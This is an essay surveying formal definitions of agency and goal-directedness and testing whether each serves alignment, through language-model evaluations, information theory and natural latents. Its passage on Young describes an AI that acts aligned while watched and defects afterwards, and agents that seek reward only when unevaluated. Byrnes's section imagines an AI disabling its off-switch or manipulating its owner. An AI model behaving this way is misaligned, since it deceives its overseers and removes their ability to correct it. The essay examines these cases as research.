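Everitt and colleagues gave eight models tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, but the model could measure as often as it liked. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, and used the results to simulate how well it could have done on the task. If random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres, full use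 of the model's ability would give 17, and the model built one of 16.5, it would score 0.75.

Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The order of the models was fairly consistent across tasks, so the score seems to measure a stable difference between them.

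The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as giving short answers. The score also doesn't depend on why the tower is being built, because building it is the whole goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the behaviour and internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated to a goal square in grids of up to 15 × 15 cells. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. They suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys mean progress.

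They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes while running. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, so the model may not have been using the map in the form they decoded.

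### Coherence in language models

Other researchers test whether a model's choices fit a utility function. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models are more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices proves little. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most desirable. They had each model choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a moderate improvement to some alternative, it should also prefer a larger improvement of the same kind.

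Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and another statement kept the right order throughout, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Letting GPT-5.4 models reason first improved their results, but the mid-sized model was more coherent (74.3%) than the largest (58.6%).

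A model can pass this test without strong preferences. One that always chose the other statement would pass every time, because its preference for the ladder would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and its choices changed unusually little from one end of a ladder to the other. The test also favors some goals over others, because Ajayi and colleagues decided in advance which end of each ladder was better. A model that consistently preferred the end they considered worse would be coherent but would fail.

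Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether these preferences affect anything else a model does. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

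Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Entries that would fund a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no outcome attached. A fitted utility function can therefore describe which statement a model picks without describing what it will work for.

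Expected utility depends on beliefs as well as preferences, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if the chance of rain is 30%, and a train is late on half of wet days and a tenth of dry ones, the chance of a late train must be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. Coherence on problems like this varied by a factor of about 4.5 across seven leading models, and incoherent answers were more likely to be wrong. But the rescuer and the arsonist could agree on every probability, so a test of beliefs leaves out goals.

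### What happens to the goal

The definitions differ in how they treat the content of a goal and in what somebody has to supply before using them:

| Definition | Content of the goal | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | Omitted from the conditions, but recoverable from choices | The options and the differences that count |
| Universal intelligence | An input from each environment, averaged over all of them | A programming language for weighting environments |
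| Empowerment | Omitted | Actions, sensors and a time horizon |
| Individual power | An input | A list of possible goals |
| Causal test for agents | Partly recovered: which variable matters, but not which way | Variables and a means of changing each one |
| MEG with a known utility function | An input, but wanting and avoiding score the same | The utility function |
| MEG with an unknown utility function | Recovered as far as behaviour allows | The variables the goal might concern |
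| Share of ability used (GD) | An input | A task, a way to score it and tests of ability |
| Frame-dependent agency | Left to the observer | A reference frame |

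## Checking whether a narrow definition of agency serves alignment

Most of the definitions in the table lose some or all of a goal's content. How much that matters depends on what someone wants to find out. Shannon could leave out meaning because changing only the meanings of messages did not change his engineer's answer. The same test works here: keep a system's abilities as they are, swap its goal for another, and see whether the answer changes. Alignment includes at least three problems to try it on:

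- Limiting what a system can learn or affect.
- Detecting that a system pursues some long-range goal.
- Establishing that the goal is one people endorse.

### Limits

*Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) describes hypothetical engineers who build secure equipment and worry that it leaks its internal signals by radio. They make sure the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but an adversary still extracts information using subtler statistics. If the engineers instead make the mutual information between the two zero, no analysis of the leaked signal can reveal anything about the internal ones.

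Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the equipment emits a radio pulse for −1 or 1 and stays silent for 0. The correlation between the signal and the pulse is zero, because a pulse goes with −1 as often as with 1. But an eavesdropper who hears silence knows the signal is 0, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

When the mutual information between a message and what an eavesdropper intercepts is zero, the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message, whatever their goal. An AI system's goal likewise makes no difference to things it cannot affect, but to identify those things engineers need channel capacity instead of mutual information. Suppose a system could operate a switch in a power station but has never touched it. The mutual information between its choices and the switch is zero because it has made the same choice every time, but the capacity is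 one bit because it could still operate the switch. If the engineers cut the wire, the capacity falls to zero, and the system cannot operate the switch for any purpose.

Goals matter again if the limit is above zero. With one bit a day, a system can tell somebody whether to take an umbrella, or tell an accomplice when to start a fire. Engineers can enforce that limit without knowing the system's goal, but they need to know the goal to judge whether the limit is safe.

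Some readers of Wentworth's post objected that nobody can confirm from data that mutual information is exactly zero. If two people each toss a fair coin three times, both may get heads, heads, tails. An estimate from that record alone would give 0.92 bits of mutual information, even though the coins are unrelated. Engineers can also overlook a channel, such as the vibrations of the equipment, and a proof that nothing leaks covers only the channels in their model.

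### Detection

An auditor might want to know whether a system is steering towards some outcome years away. The answer is yes both for a system that aims to protect a building for the next ten years and for one that aims to burn it down ten years from now. MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, gives the same score for seeking an outcome as for avoiding it, which is not a drawback for this auditor.

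The auditor still needs some information about the goal. If a system's only goal is to put out today's fire, the answer is no, so the definition has to keep the goal's time range. The choice of variables also matters, because an auditor who checks only for goals about buildings will miss a system that is trying to accumulate money. MEG is calculated from behaviour, so it can't reveal a goal that has not yet affected that behaviour.

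Wentworth hopes that exact definitions of goals and optimisation would let people inspect a trained system directly and see whether it contains a goal very different from the intended one. A definition that leaves out what a goal is about might be enough to find a goal inside the system, but not to compare it with the intended one.

### Endorsement and opposite goals

If the rescuer's goal were replaced with the arsonist's, people would no longer endorse it. If a definition of agency gives the rescuer and the arsonist the same score, no rule that uses only that score can approve one and reject the other.

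It might seem that people could bring the content back by measuring the mutual information between what they intend and what the system does. But such a measure could not detect the rewired controls in the previous section, and it can't detect a system that disobeys either. Suppose a gardener wants the greenhouse vents open on half of all days and shut on the other half, in no particular pattern. The table compares five possible controllers:

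| Controller | Mutual information with the gardener's wish | Share of days when the vents are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 1 bit | 0 |
| Complies 89% of the time | 0.5 bits | 0.11 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does the opposite 89% of the time | 0.5 bits | 0.89 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit | 1 |

A controller that always does what the gardener wishes and one that always does the opposite both score 1 bit, because anyone who knows the wish can predict what either will do. Mutual information is therefore higher for a controller that is wrong every day than for one that is wrong on half the days.

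The last column separates them with a distortion measure that is 0 if the vents are as the gardener wants and 1 if they are not. Somebody has to supply this measure, because the probabilities alone don't show that opening the vents is the right response when the gardener wants them open.

High mutual information can still be useful. If someone has wired the controller backwards, the gardener can press "shut" to open the vents, much as Kelly's gambler could bet against tips that were usually wrong. But pressing the opposite button would not work on a controller that figures out what the gardener really wants and does the opposite, even though its mutual information with the gardener's wish is also one bit.

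### Young's account of drift and deception

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) uses mutual information to distinguish two ways an AI system can go wrong. Young imagines two gardening systems whose owners want native plants in a natural style. Alpha has come to believe that beauty means imported tulips in perfect hexagons, and openly plants them. Young calls this *goal drift*. Beta understands what its owner wants but wants to save effort, so it grows native flowers while the owner is watching and replaces them with plain grass afterwards, which is *deceptive alignment*.

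Young expects an ideally aligned system to meet three conditions:

- The mutual information between the human's goal and the system's goal is about as high as the entropy of the human's goal.
- The mutual information between the system's goal and its behaviour is about as high as the entropy of the system's goal.
- Given the system's goal, its behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is watching.

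The controller that always does the opposite of what the gardener wants meets all three conditions. This does not contradict Young, who presents the conditions as what we would expect of an aligned system, not as proof that a system is aligned. But it is a serious gap, because the controller shows neither drift nor deception under Young's formulas even though its goal is the opposite of the gardener's. Young discusses several limitations, such as the difficulty of measuring a language model's goals, but not this one.

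One of Young's signs of deception, that a system's behaviour reveals less about its real goal when someone is watching, has a similar weakness. Suppose a controller wants the opposite of whatever the gardener wants, but complies when the gardener is present. Its action is the opposite of its goal when it is watched and the same as its goal when it isn't, so the action reveals the goal completely in both situations, and the mutual information is one bit either way. Young's third condition does catch this controller, because if the gardener is present half the time, knowing whether the gardener is there provides one bit about the controller's action even when its goal is already known.

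Young also proposes an experiment in which a simulated agent can collect items of type G, which its designers want, or type S, which earn it a higher reward only when nobody is evaluating it. Young predicts that the agent's goal will have low mutual information with the designers' goal, unlike an aligned agent's. But the designers always want type G, so their goal has zero entropy and the mutual information is zero for every agent, including a perfectly obedient one. The experimenters could fix this by changing which item they want from one episode to the next. They would still need a measure of mismatch to catch an agent that always collected the wrong item.

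### Definitions that hold up under pressure

Wentworth wants exact definitions because a rough one may fail once somebody optimises for it. He tells a story about a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made and produced tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a stand-in for what people value stops being a good one when they make it the target.

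Wentworth sees two ways this could happen with AI. People who rate a system's actions will sometimes rate bad ones as good, so the system learns to make things look good. Or the ratings may be right, but the system learns a goal that matches them only in situations like those it was trained on. He therefore argues that researchers should look for "True Names", his term for mathematical formulations that keep working however hard someone optimises. He cites mutual information as evidence that such formulations exist.

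Some readers raised the good objection that the radio engineers were shutting out an adversary, while alignment aims to build a system that is on people's side. The engineers' problem was about limits, and the eavesdropper's goal made no difference to it, so their success doesn't show that anyone can find an equally clean definition of what people value.

Others thought Wentworth was asking for unattainable perfection. He answered that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not of approximation. If a stand-in is never more than half a point away from the true value, the option with the highest stand-in score is at most one point worse than the best option. The stand-in fails badly only if it is far from the true value somewhere, as the nail count was after the factory began making tiny nails.

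Another objection was that human values are too messy for a clean definition. People's preferences conflict, and nobody has a clear rule for deciding which impulses are values and which are biases. Wentworth pointed out that the value of a nail is complicated too, yet competition and reputation lead manufacturers to make good nails, and economists have exact theories of markets. He hoped for a similar "pointer" to human values, a simple procedure for finding them without anyone having to write them down. The objector replied that markets work this way only under fairly normal conditions, and that a clever enough factory owner could get around them. Wentworth agreed, but thought the theory was useful because it showed when the market would fail.

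### When the system can change what people want

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that agency has a useful True Name. His main worry is that people's goals can change. An AI system could prevent its owner from switching it off by disabling the switch, or by persuading the owner not to want to use it. People call that kind of persuasion manipulation, but they also want AI systems to tell them things, and even plain facts can change what a person wants.

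Requiring zero mutual information doesn't help here, because an adviser with no effect on its listeners would be useless. Byrnes considers an adviser that informs people without caring what they end up wanting. He rejects this idea because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

Byrnes also considers *Vingean agency*, the idea that we recognise an agent when we can predict the result of its actions better than the actions themselves. For example, a beginner can predict that a chess master will win, but not which moves the master will play. He objects that a person brainwashed by an AI into wanting to make paperclips would still be an agent in this sense if they carried out a clever plan to make them. The definition leaves out where the goal came from, which matters to anyone who wants AI to protect human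 agency.

Byrnes suggests that people tell advice from manipulation partly by whether they approve of it, and partly by an intuition that free choices have no earlier cause. An AI that could predict people well would have little use for that intuition. His conclusion is a guess he reached while looking for a way to build safe AI that resembles the human brain.

Wentworth argued in reply that some definition of non-manipulation probably exists. A general problem-solver has to break problems into smaller ones and may hand each to a separate part of itself. If those parts took over one another's goals whenever that helped with their own task, the whole system could not solve anything complicated. So any powerful intelligence must have found a way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, though Wentworth admitted that the argument doesn't reveal how. Byrnes doubted that human minds have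 such separate parts, since someone rushing to dry a wool sweater before going out still has the evening in mind and so won't shrink it in a hot dryer.

### Agency in general or particular problems

Researchers also disagree about whether to look for a general theory of agency. *We are confused about agency*, a 2026 post, is named after a common saying among researchers who study the mathematical foundations of agency. Its author is about 65% confident that the saying is wrong. Economics, statistics, game theory and computer science already offer a lot of insight into agency, and it may be like biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms.

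The post recommends working on the particular confusions that matter for safety. One is communication, or how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read. Another is *corrigibility*, which means that a system reliably lets people correct it. The author connects communication to people's trust in the system, and corrigibility to the system's trust in people. A similar view in the comments is that agents are a loose group of things that learn and plan, with no natural sharp definition, so it is better to study the safety of particular algorithms.

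Several readers disagreed:

- **A better theory may be waiting.** One reader argued that expected utility theory has anomalies that point to a replacement, much as problems with space and time led to Einstein's theory. The author saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and compared AI safety to landing on the moon, an engineering task with a definite aim. Another reader thought that safety research had only got as far as the basic rocket equation.
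- **Minds can change themselves.** A system that modifies itself might discard whatever made it trustworthy. On this view, researchers need a general understanding of minds to know which parts will last. The author accepted that the necessary concepts might be central to what a mind is, but still thought it a mistake to study minds in general when the aim is to understand trust.

The three problems suggest that both sides are partly right. A general theory might settle whether a goal will survive a system's changes to itself, because the answer could be the same for good and bad goals. But people also need to learn what the goal is and be able to correct it if it is wrong, and they can't learn that from a theory that ignores content.

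Formalising too early is also a risk. Researchers with a mathematical background have described rushing to an exact definition of a concept such as goal-directedness and then studying the definition instead of the concept. They recommend returning often to the intended uses and preferring an accurate account to an elegant one. Wentworth advises trying a definition on at least three uses that are as different as possible. Limits, detection and endorsement would make a reasonable set, and a definition that did well on the first two could still fail on the third.

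### What behaviour can't show about a goal

If a definition of agency needs content, the agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while considering AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them.

They divided an agent into a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a man drinks tea every morning although coffee is also available. At least three explanations fit:

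| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | He takes what he wants most |
| Coffee | He takes what he wants least |
| Neither | He takes tea out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward. Watching someone in more situations doesn't help, because a person who always takes what he wants least will act, in every situation, exactly like a person with the opposite wants who always takes what he wants most.

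Preferring simpler explanations barely counts against the second one, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program. Turning the first explanation's program into the second's only requires reversing all the values and choosing the lowest instead of the highest, so the two programs are almost equally long. The explanation from habit is among the simplest, since it needs only a description of the behaviour.

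Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that any account of a real person that we would find reasonable is more complicated than these explanations, because it would have to include every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. The results depend to some extent on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they argue that the results hold for any reasonable language.

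An AI system that guessed wrong could do a lot of harm. Suppose a waiter robot doesn't know whether the man values tea at 1 and coffee at −1, or the reverse. If it always serves tea, he may get −1 when he could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, whichever drink he prefers. It cannot guarantee a smaller average loss than 1, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that gives the same bound for any system that knows nothing about the true reward.

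Expected utility theory could recover the rescuer's goal from choices because it assumes that people choose what they prefer. Without that assumption, a hopelessly incompetent rescuer could be indistinguishable from an arsonist. Researchers can also examine an AI system's internal workings, which gives them more evidence than behaviour alone. But they would still have to decide which part represents the quantity that the goal concerns, and whether the system is trying to raise or lower it.

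Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. No amount of observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann were not pessimistic, because people judge one another's wants all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. An AI system with a few of them built in might be able to learn the rest from data.

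### Natural latents

To state a goal's content to an AI system, people also need to know that it understands their concepts. A person may think in terms of fires and buildings while a neural network uses quite different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another agent's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the intended use as translating between a network's internal model and a person's.

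A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose Alice has two close-up photographs of the same bicycle, taken against unrelated backgrounds. She explains what they have in common by the bicycle's colour. The colour is a *natural latent* because it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the colour, one photograph provides no further information about the other.
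- **Redundancy.** Either photograph is enough to determine the colour.

Bob makes the same predictions about the photographs but explains them by the bicycle's serial number, which determines its colour, size and date of manufacture. Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent Bob uses will determine the colour if it also meets the mediation condition. Both photographs show the colour, and everything they have in common must come through Bob's latent, so his latent must determine the colour. Alice therefore doesn't need to know how Bob thinks to be sure that a translation exists.

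They also proved that only natural latents provide this guarantee. Bob could use the first photograph as his latent, since it explains everything the two photographs have in common. So anything Alice can be certain of finding in his latent must be visible in the first photograph. The same argument applies to the second photograph, which gives the redundancy condition. If Alice had used the serial number, she could not have been certain of finding it in Bob's latent, because Bob might think only in colours.

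Temperature, Carnap's example of a successful explicatum, is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of a gas is enough to estimate its temperature, and given the temperature, distant portions provide almost no information about each other.

The theorems allow for small errors of this kind. In one example, Carol tosses a coin whose bias she doesn't know 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The side that comes up more often in the first batch will nearly always do so in the second, so seeing the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that winner.

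Not everything has a natural latent. For example, a fair binary digit and a copy that is wrong 11% of the time are related, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty. If Alice uses the original digit as her latent, the copy leaves half a bit of uncertainty about it, which violates redundancy. If she uses no latent, the half bit of information they share remains unexplained, which violates mediation.

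The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth showed that near agreement is not enough. Suppose a machine receives a random message of a million binary digits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that it copies the message perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated. Each allows a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ that the other is right. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the length of the message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, a million bits, while Bob's is empty.

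Readers disagreed about whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a single short paper can rightly change how a scientist thinks about the brain, so small differences in evidence should sometimes lead to very different concepts. Another thought the result made natural latents less useful for specifying what people mean when they give an AI system a goal. Wentworth later found a way to construct latents that stay closer together when predictions nearly agree, but he called the resulting bound "mediocre" because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

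The 2025 theorems may apply to fewer cases than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped. The theorems concern latents that each observation determines, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a looser, partly random kind of natural latent exists, one of this stricter kind does too. They withdrew that claim in the online version of *Natural Latents* after finding a fatal flaw in the proof.

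Agents who share an exact natural latent may still label its values differently. Alice might write 0 for red and 1 for blue, and Bob the reverse. This matters less than it did for the greenhouse controllers, because Alice and Bob can match their labels by comparing what they predict about the photographs from each label. But Wentworth and Lorell's conditions concern only what agents predict, not what they want. If the rescuer and the arsonist make the same predictions about a burning building, "the fire is out" can be a natural latent for both of them, and each will understand what the other means by it.
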